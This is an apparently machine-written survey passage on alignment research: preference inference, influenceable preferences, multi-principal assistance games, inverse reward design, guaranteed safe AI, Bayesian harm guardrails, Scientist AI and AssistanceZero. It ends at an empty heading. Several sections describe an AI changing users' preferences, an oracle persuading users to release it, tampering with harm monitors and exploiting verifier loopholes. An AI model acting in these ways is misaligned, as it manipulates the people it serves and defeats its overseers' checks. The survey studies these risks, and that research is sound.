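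In the tea example, it is enough to assume that people usually take what they like. But that assumption misled the robot whose owner kept pressing the coffee button because it was under her thumb. A designer could also assume that when someone scowls at a drink and pours it away, she chose it by mistake. Neither assumption follows from behaviour, since an anti-rational Harriet might scowl at the drinks she loves.

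Some researchers have written particular biases into the model by hand. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to overvalue the near future. Rohin Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the biases. They started with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to someone who made systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this was a promising first attempt.

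In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a handwritten list of human biases may omit important ones, while a machine that learns the biases must assume some limit on the kinds of error people can make. They suggest resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning.

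Suppose Harriet walks to the study, finds the door locked and goes back for the key. A robot that assumes she plans perfectly can't explain the wasted trip. If it assumes she thinks only a few steps ahead, it can infer that she wants to enter the study. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite programs that infer goals from failed plans in this way, and work in which assuming limited planning made goal inference faster. This assumption also gives a machine a reason to put more weight on decisions that people have thought about for longer.

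Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this idea "may" avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It rules out the anti-rational Harriet by assumption, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann said any solution would have to do. They had considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult in practice, and they objected that it treats evolution's goals as people's own. Inferring what someone wants from life is also much harder than inferring that she wants to open a door.

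Russell already accepts that machines will need good models of how people think, so his proposal can accommodate these results. But a machine can then use human behaviour to correct its mistakes only within the limits of the psychological model its designers gave it.

### When the machine can change what people want

Even a perfect model of Harriet's psychology may not identify one objective, because her preferences can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem. Russell is one of the co-authors. They extend the MDP so that each step moves both the world and the person, with probability

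P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where θ now stands for her current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action by the AI can therefore change how she will judge its later actions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all of these probabilities and reward functions, so that whatever difficulties remain don't come from ignorance.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially assigns a value of −100 to every step on which the AI shows him one. After seeing the first, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and assigns +100 to each further one. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original state.

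In a ten-step example, doing nothing scores 0. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 if each step is evaluated by his preferences at the time, but −1,000 if every step is evaluated by his original preferences. No policy is best under both his original and his changed preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims that a designer might give the AI. The third column of the table shows the result of applying each aim to Bob, starting from his original state.

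| Aim | Whose preferences count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
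| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on this |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
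| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could have | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already use some of these aims implicitly. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble the first row. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the second, which may help explain why they flatter users. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that an AI that maximises real-time reward will change someone if doing so raises the average reward per step and the AI plans far enough ahead.

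A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

The third row of the table covers Russell's 2017 suggestion that AI serve people's original preferences. This protects the original Bob, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI will keep him that way, even if he later starts to have doubts.

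Judging by original preferences can also make someone permanently unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which lets the AI influence a person only if every version of her would judge the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This guarantees that no version is worse off on average by its own standards. It also gives every version a veto, so an AI tutor could not help a pupil if one of her possible selves would rather not have learned.

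A richer model can account for changes that come from a person finding out what she likes. If that is all Harriet is doing, as Cyert and DeGroot's diner was, she has fixed preferences that she and the robot can discover together. More information doesn't settle Bob's case, since the AI already knows everything relevant. The same numbers could also describe a different situation, in which most people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal model can't always determine the right aim, and that designers must judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

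*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, claiming that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system. If so, a high rate of satisfied requests can't show whether the system respects its users or has shaped what they ask for.

### When the machine serves several people

Russell argues that a machine can handle disagreement between people by predicting each person's preferences separately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell also co-authored, extends the assistance game to several humans, each with her own reward function. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, usually the sum, but each person wants only to maximise her own. She may therefore do better by misleading the robot, whereas the human in the original game had every reason to teach it accurately.

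Suppose Harriet wants the flat at 18 degrees and her flatmate Tom wants it at 22. Each of them sets the thermostat for one evening, and a robot then keeps the flat at the average of the two settings. If both are honest, it picks 20. Tom can do better by setting the thermostat to

2 × 22 − 18 = 26,

which brings the average up to 22. If Harriet expects this, her best reply is 2 × 18 − 26 = 10. Fickinger and colleagues show that a standard IRL method has the same weakness, because it chooses rewards that reproduce the average features of all the demonstrations it receives. In their grid-world test, one simulated person did best by being honest alongside one partner and by misleading the robot alongside another.

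A theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 implies that no method of choosing a robot's behaviour from several people's demonstrations can, in general, give each person a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. If people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards, a deterministic method can do this only if it limits the outcomes to two or lets one person decide. Methods that use chance do little better.

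Misleading the robot can be unpleasant, though. In a follow-up later that year with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) used this to encourage honesty. To exaggerate successfully, Tom has to spend an evening at 26 degrees. Suppose he loses 1 point an evening for each degree away from his ideal. Each degree of exaggeration then loses him 1 point on the evening he sets the thermostat and gains him half a point on each evening the robot controls it. He does better by being honest if the robot will be in charge for only one evening, but by exaggerating if it will be in charge for thirty.

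Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that nobody gains by misleading the robot if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M and each person gives her own demonstration more than M times the weight of the robot's action. Smaller weights also help. In an election with three voters and three options, a voter might have reason to misreport for a third of her possible preferences if voting has no direct consequences for her, but only for a ninth if those consequences matter to her as much as the result.

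Their example of a system without this protection is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users lost nothing by sending it extreme messages, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

Even honest choices may not reveal how much people value each option. Suppose two people value option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.4, while a third values them at 0 and 1. If each person demonstrates their favourite, the robot observes two choices of A and one of B. But A has a total value of 1.2 and B has 1.8, so a robot that follows the majority loses 0.6. The July paper proposes a method that stops people from repeating a choice, so that their later choices reveal how they rank the other options. In the worst case, the best possible total still exceeds the total achieved by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

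The example also assumes that 0.6 means the same for each person. Fickinger and colleagues make rewards comparable by assuming that each person's add up to 1, which no observation of their choices could confirm. Behaviour also can't show whether the robot should add up people's rewards or look after the person who is worst off. If one plan gives Harriet 10 and Tom nothing, and another gives them 4 each, adding up favours the first plan, by 10 to 8, while looking after the worst off favours the second. The model can easily include more reward functions and, to some extent, people's incentives to lie, but the rule for combining their rewards has to come from outside it.

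### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether even one person's values take the form of a reward function. Their first reason is that some options are incomparable, which was also a problem in the off-switch game. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. An AI that follows a single utility function may steer her towards the option that function ranks higher before she has formed a preference.

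Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second reason is that a preference is only a ranking. If a robot has a record of Harriet choosing one hotel over another but not of her reasons, it can't predict what she would think of a houseboat. They think people build their preferences from reasons and concepts such as honesty or health. In their model, a person evaluates her options by several standards, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then acts.

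Russell's definition of preferences, which covers gambles over complete futures, is broad enough to include much of this. It can represent someone who cares about keeping a promise, whereas a reward that depends only on the present state can't unless the state records the promise. But a broader definition also makes preferences harder to infer, which worsens Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, but if her utility function can take any form, she might equally value only that exact sequence of purchases.

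Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying models with several utilities, or with ranges of utility, which can represent incomparable options. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that these models only postpone the difficulty. Before it acts, the machine must still weigh the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask someone, and asking about every decision is impractical. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a human assistant has the same three choices, and the machine needs to ask only when no option is at least as good as the others by every standard.

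Spizzirri also argues that assistance games don't escape Hume's point that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. The games use behaviour to fill in the details of a person's utility function, but he regards the assumption that people have such functions as a value judgement. He thinks the assumption is false because he accepts the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's influential but disputed view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

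His more distinctive argument is that AI changes what values mean. Suppose designers train an assistant to get people's consent, which the designers understand as explicit approval. Over the years, the assistant builds such a rapport with users that they approve things they would once have refused. They have consented in the original sense, but consent now has a second sense that the designers had no reason to consider.

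Spizzirri therefore criticises specifications that have stopped changing. This criticism can still apply to an assistance-game robot, which keeps learning, but only about which θ in a fixed set is correct. It can learn how much Harriet cares about explicit approval, but not that she cares about manipulation if no θ in the set includes it. This is the missing-feature problem that Milli and colleagues studied, except that here the feature didn't exist when the designers drew up the set. Spizzirri acknowledges that he hasn't proved that every fixed specification must fail.

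Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning suits limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. They also accept that uncertainty about the utility function may prevent some dangerous incentives. But they think a general assistant that works with someone for years should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy that person's preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

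This gives designers a source for the judgements that Bob's case and the thermostat require. An assistant could decline to recruit Bob to a conspiracy theory because a good assistant doesn't do that, whatever he would think of it afterwards. It might still be uncertain what the role requires and consult people about it. Their answers would be evidence about a shared standard, which those people could disagree about, change later or try to skew in their own favour.

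## Unfamiliar environments and incomplete world models, 2017 to 2026

Anyone who writes a standard for an assistant, or a reward function for a robot, has certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and as poor evidence about anything else.

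In one example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then comes across lava, which she never considered, and a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into it. Rob may know exactly where the lava is and which route is shortest, but it doesn't know what Alice thinks of lava because nothing in the design environment required her to specify that.

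### A written reward as evidence

Let R̃ be the reward function Alice wrote, R a candidate for what she really wants, and M the environment she designed for. Let V(R̃, R) be the reward, by the standard of R, that a robot following R̃ would collect in M. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in M:

P(R̃ | R, M) = exp(β × V(R̃, R)) / Z(R).

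Here β measures how good a designer Alice is, and Z(R) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. This is the formula for a noisily rational person whose choice is what to write. Bayes's rule then gives

P(R | R̃, M) ∝ P(R̃ | R, M) × P(R).

Suppose going round the grass loses 1 point for the extra time. Crossing it is worth either −3 or 0 to Alice, and Rob initially thinks the two values equally likely. Alice writes a reward function that sends Rob round. With β = 1, she would do this with probability 0.88 if she dislikes crossing and 0.27 if she doesn't mind. Rob's probability that she dislikes it therefore rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

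There is no lava in M, so her opinion of lava doesn't affect V for any reward function she could have written. Rob learns something about grass, but its probabilities about lava don't change, even if the reward function gives lava a number.

Calculating Z(R) is hard because the robot must plan for every reward function Alice might have written. As a shortcut, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot work out how R̃ would make it behave in M, treat that behavior as expert demonstrations, and run ordinary IRL on them. The better the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards, the more of these demonstrations it uses.

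### Why Rob avoids the lava

Uncertainty about how Alice values lava isn't enough to keep Rob out of it. Suppose a route across the lava saves 2 points, and Rob thinks the crossing itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice. The average is 0, so by the averaging argument a robot that maximises expected reward will take the shortcut.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. It samples reward functions from its posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case score. The lava route could score −10 + 2 = −8, so Rob goes around the lava. Taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it for the whole path. A small sample can easily include one reward function that gives lava a low reward, but it may not include one that gives every dangerous terrain a low reward.

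Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for comparing rewards. Suppose route A is worth 2 and route B is worth 1 under one reward function, while A is worth 5 and B is worth 7 under another. If B is the reference point, A scores +1 or −2, so a cautious robot takes B. If A is the reference point, B scores −1 or +2, so the same robot takes A. The reference point acts as a default that the robot leaves only when an alternative scores higher under every reward function in the sample. In preliminary tests, the best default was the robot's typical behaviour in the design environment, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

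They tested the method on simulated maps and counted how often robots entered lava. The design map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map was 5 per cent lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had either a separate reading for each terrain or two sensors. The two sensors had always agreed until they encountered lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava and headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

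In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. When the designer's reward was a direct function of those measurements, the robot still avoided lava much better than one that took the reward literally. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

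The designers were simulated, and the reward functions were simple weighted sums. The robot also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. It avoids anything new, so it would go around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the best remedy. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the robot ask the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons it would learn the most from. Their method did substantially better in test environments than the original inverse reward design. The designer can compare two poor behaviours, so she doesn't have to know the best one.

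### Pessimists with a mentor

Rob knows what its movements will do and is unsure only how Alice will rate the results. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is also unsure how the world works. Like AIXI, it receives a reward at each step and gives a probability to every world model in a very large collection. It ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fraction c, such as 0.95. It then chooses

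the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over the models ν in this set,

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that π would earn if ν were true.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 0.7 a day with its usual soap, and its leading model predicts 0.9 if it mixes two cleaning fluids. A rival model fits the robot's observations so far equally well but predicts that mixing the fluids will end all reward for ever. If the rival has a probability of 1 per cent, an agent that maximises expected reward values mixing at 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89 and mixes them. With c at 0.995, the pessimist's set of models includes the rival, so the pessimist values mixing at 0 and keeps using the soap.

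An agent this cautious would never discover anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. Before each action, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It then calculates the reward it would get if the modeled mentor took over in that world. The real mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

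Robust MDP methods also plan for a worst case, but Cohen and Hutter point out that these methods need roughly accurate transition probabilities for every state. An agent could learn these probabilities only by visiting the disastrous states it is supposed to avoid.

### What pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. Nobody has to list the events in advance. For an event E, let w be the agent's prior probability for a "doomed" model, which matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

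(1 − c) / w.

The proof relies on the doomed model and the true one making the same predictions until E happens. Evidence before then can't favour either model, so the doomed model loses probability only if the true one does. A true model seldom loses much. For example, the chance that its probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. While the doomed model remains in the set, any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks.

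If w is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires c to be above 0.99999. More complicated events have smaller values of w and so require still more pessimism, which means no single setting gives a useful bound for every event. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true model and its doomed twin have time to gain probability.

The theorem covers a robot that might seize its own reward button, provided nobody has done so before. It also covers unprecedented events that people would welcome. The agent can still improve on its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor always flips a fair coin, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. In general, its policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

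The agent takes far too much computation to run with any rich collection of models, and the collection must include the true model. The performance results cover only the long run, because irreversible traps like Hutter's choice between heaven and hell rule out any general limit on what an agent loses while it learns. The theorem also doesn't rule out disasters that the mentor causes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

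In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Russell, proposed checking an AI from outside, whatever its motives. Because testing can miss failures, they want developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a deeper theory of bridges.

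A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself, which a laboratory that makes DNA to order can illustrate:

- A world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. Here it relates molecular structures to disease.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. Here it rules out sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins.
- A verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Here it checks that the risk from each sequence is below a set limit.

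The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked.

Theorems about assistance games apply only to a robot that is already trying to maximise a person's reward. The AI in a guaranteed safe system does not need this goal and can be a black box, as long as its actions pass the verifier. But the guarantee covers only the specification, so a laboratory that rejected every sequence would count as safe even though it was useless.

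The AI must also be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to seek more. A robot that maximises someone's reward always has a reason to seek more unless the reward has a limit.

The two approaches can be combined. Dalrymple and colleagues list the assistance game as one source of specifications, and suggest verifying that an AI is "provably beneficial" to the human within the game. The world model would then have to include assumptions about how the human's behaviour relates to her preferences, so the difficulties that Armstrong, Mindermann, Skalse and Abate found would apply here too. For narrower tasks, such as translating a program between programming languages, people can often write the specification without knowing anyone's deeper preferences.

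### A bound on the probability of harm

A verifier needs a way to limit risk when nobody knows which world model is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. A majority vote may overlook that member's warning, but the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest estimate that any member gives.

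In practice, some theories fit the evidence much better than others. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those above it. If the true theory has prior probability p, and α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

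This holds for every action at every time, even if the environment keeps changing.

Suppose a robot starts with four equally likely theories. After some experience, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. Under these theories, a planned action has a 1, 2, 30 and 90 per cent chance of doing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 5 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average and blocked anything above 10 per cent would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the robot keeps the first three theories, so the bound is 30 per cent and the guardrail blocks the action. Because p is 0.25, the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 80 per cent. Lowering α to 0.01 raises this to just under 96 per cent, but the robot then keeps all four theories and the bound rises to 90 per cent.

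A theory can describe both how the world works and what counts as harm. Two theories may both predict that suction will shred the papers on the study floor but differ on whether this would harm the owner. The bound then covers uncertainty about both the environment and the objective in a single calculation.

The guardrail can also discourage tampering. Under one theory, "harm" may mean that harm has occurred, and under another, that a monitor has recorded it. While the monitor works, evidence can't distinguish the two theories, so both are likely to stay in the set if α is small enough. If interfering with the monitor is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

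Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails with an agent that played a simulated ten-armed slot machine. The machine exploded if a payoff was too high, so reward conflicted with safety. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, which kept the agent safe but left it earning little. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so its guarantee brought no clear practical advantage there.

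An agent that correctly estimates the risk of each action can still cause a lot of harm in total. If it takes 25 actions that each have a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent.

The paper leaves several problems open, including how to calculate the posterior for realistic theories and how to limit false alarms. A simple theory that wrongly predicts disaster may survive any amount of evidence, as Cohen and Hutter's doomed models do.

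### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) included this kind of guardrail in a broader plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only answers questions, whereas Russell wants a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. The Scientist AI's world model generates theories about what causes the data it has seen, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

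As a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. It must be at least as capable as the agent, which might otherwise find a way to evade it. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build the guardrail by retraining an existing model to generate explanations. In the long term, they want to train the whole system from scratch to approximate Bayesian probabilities. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because the correct probabilities are the only best solution to the training objective and more computation should bring the system closer to them.

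The Scientist AI must also distinguish between a statement being true and someone having written it. A language model that learns to imitate text may repeat common errors. The Scientist AI would instead treat a statement's truth as one possible cause of its appearing in the data, alongside others such as the writer's wish to deceive.

A machine that only answers questions can still influence people. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models one that has the goal of escaping and may choose answers that persuade its users to release it. One remedy is to let it choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. Bengio and colleagues instead try to keep the machine from having any goals. They train it on fixed data, give it no memory between questions, and suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The last measure addresses predictions that come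 true because people believe them, such as a forecast that swings an election.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a theory might contain a hidden agenda. They argue that such a theory would be longer than an honest one and therefore less probable, by a factor of 1,024 if the agenda takes ten extra bits to describe. They also expect it to predict the data less well. But if it predicted perfectly until some future moment, evidence from before that moment would not reduce its probability relative to the honest theory. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

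People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a given goal would do next and acting on the answers. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

### When the world differs from the model

All these guarantees depend on a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, in which case a proof would show only that the AI is safe in the model.

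They reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a plan is provably safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the plan should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and transparently, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. This makes the proof more trustworthy but may leave the AI able to do very little. For example, a household robot could hardly move if it had to be safe even when someone threw herself in front of it.

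The value of ε must also hold for the plans the AI proposes. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find ones the model is wrong about. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. That is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can inspect. They don't show that people could build and check an equally accurate model.

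Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI while it runs for signs that the model is wrong. A backup system could then take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period and requiring a new check before it continues. These precautions work best when errors show up before they do serious harm. A monitor might detect strange sensor readings as soon as Rob approached the lava, but it would have little to detect if an AI designed a drug whose side effects took ten years to appear.

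## Attempts to build agents that remain uncertain about goals, 2020 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far exist only as mathematics or in small simulated worlds. The designer of a working assistant must decide how it should divide its effort between learning what the user wants and doing the task. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares two approaches. In two-stage reward learning, the agent first learns a reward function from human feedback and then maximises it. In assistance, a single policy does both, so the agent can act while it is still unsure and ask questions when they become useful.

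One of their examples is a robot that has to bake a pie for a user who is busy, without knowing which filling she prefers. Suppose she will be free in 30 minutes, the dough takes 30 minutes, and filling and baking take another 40. A two-stage robot waits for her answer before it starts, so the pie is ready after 100 minutes. An assistant makes the dough at once, because every pie needs it, and asks about the filling when she returns, so the pie is ready after 70 minutes. If she doesn't come back in time, the assistant can guess, since the wrong pie may be better than none. It also has no reason to ask about fillings that aren't in the cupboard.

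A programmer could write a "dough first" rule by hand, but the assistant works it out from its uncertainty. The assistant could also copy the two-stage robot's plan if that were best, so if it plans perfectly, it never does worse than the robot. Planning is difficult because the assistant has to solve a POMDP whose hidden state includes the user's goal.

### Early experiments with neural networks

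One way around this difficulty is to train a neural network by trial and error and let it keep track of the evidence in its memory. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) paired an assistant with a simulated user. Only the user knew which class of object to collect. Both earned +1 for each object of that class and −1 for any other. The assistant learned to collect the right objects, and when there was a penalty for moving, it earned more of the joint reward than the user did. In another experiment, the assistant could see less, and it learned to seek out information.

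Lawrence Chan used a similar method for assistance games in which the human is still learning her own preferences. He recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that standard POMDP solvers scaled badly because the robot needed a probability distribution over the human's probability distribution. A network with memory could learn to act well without anyone writing down either distribution. But his main test was a simulated slot machine with a few arms, and the "human" was one of five simple learning programs.

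### A game with 10^400 goals

The most ambitious attempt so far is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). Its assistance game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. The number is so large because the goal is a house in the building game Minecraft, and each position in it can hold any of ten block types, including air.

The human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break blocks in a shared space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. (The printed reward formula reverses its two terms, but the description in words is clear.) The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while knowing little about the house. For others, such as the final decorations, it needs to know exactly what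 the human wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts a network's actions according to the rewards that follow. A network trained this way could build a house from a known plan. When the plan was hidden, the standard version of the assistant contributed 0 per cent of the house, and the best of many variations contributed 7 per cent.

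Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn from. If an assistant is 60 per cent sure that a block belongs in a certain place, placing it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, but two times out of five the assistant loses a point for a sensible decision. The shared reward also varies with what the human does. Early in training most placements are wrong, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

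### How AssistanceZero plans

Their own method separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can calculate what each move leads to. An assistant can't do that, because it doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that reads the history h of the game so far and produces four outputs:

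- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

To choose a move, the program simulates many possible continuations. At each simulated step, it picks an assistant action that has looked good so far or that it has seldom tried, and draws a human action from the fourth output. It adds both to the history, giving h′, and estimates the reward as

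Σ P(θ | h′) × R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where θ is a possible house and P(θ | h′) comes from the third output. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the second output to estimate the rest. The averages over many simulations show which action is best.

The averaging argument doesn't apply here, because the assistant's predictions change after every simulated human action. If the human's next block is likely to show whether a wall should be stone or wood, the search can favour waiting until the human places it.

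The third output gives separate probabilities for each position. If the whole house will be either stone or wood, the output can give each block a 50% chance of being stone, but it can't represent that all the blocks will be the same material. Separate probabilities are still enough to estimate the reward, which adds up block by block. The network accounts for the connection between blocks by changing its predictions for the others after it observes one.

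In training, the assistant plays thousands of steps with a simulated human. The simulator contains the plan of each house, so it can correct the network's predictions about the goal. Memory was essential. In one comparison, an assistant with memory built 25 per cent of the house, and one without it contributed nothing. Search mattered less after training, when the network did equally well without it.

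### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant trained with an unrealistic model of a human may misread real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates the noisily rational person of earlier theories. Three others imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the people built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The last three models combined imitation with search to choose actions that were both human-like and useful.

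The table shows each model's error in predicting the actions of people building alone (lower is better) and how much of a house the model finished in ten minutes. For the two kinds of imitation model, the results are for the version that used all 18 sessions.

| Model | Prediction error | House finished in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
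| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built too quickly and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst, which is a practical example of the problem that Skalse and Abate studied in theory.

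### Results with simulated and real people

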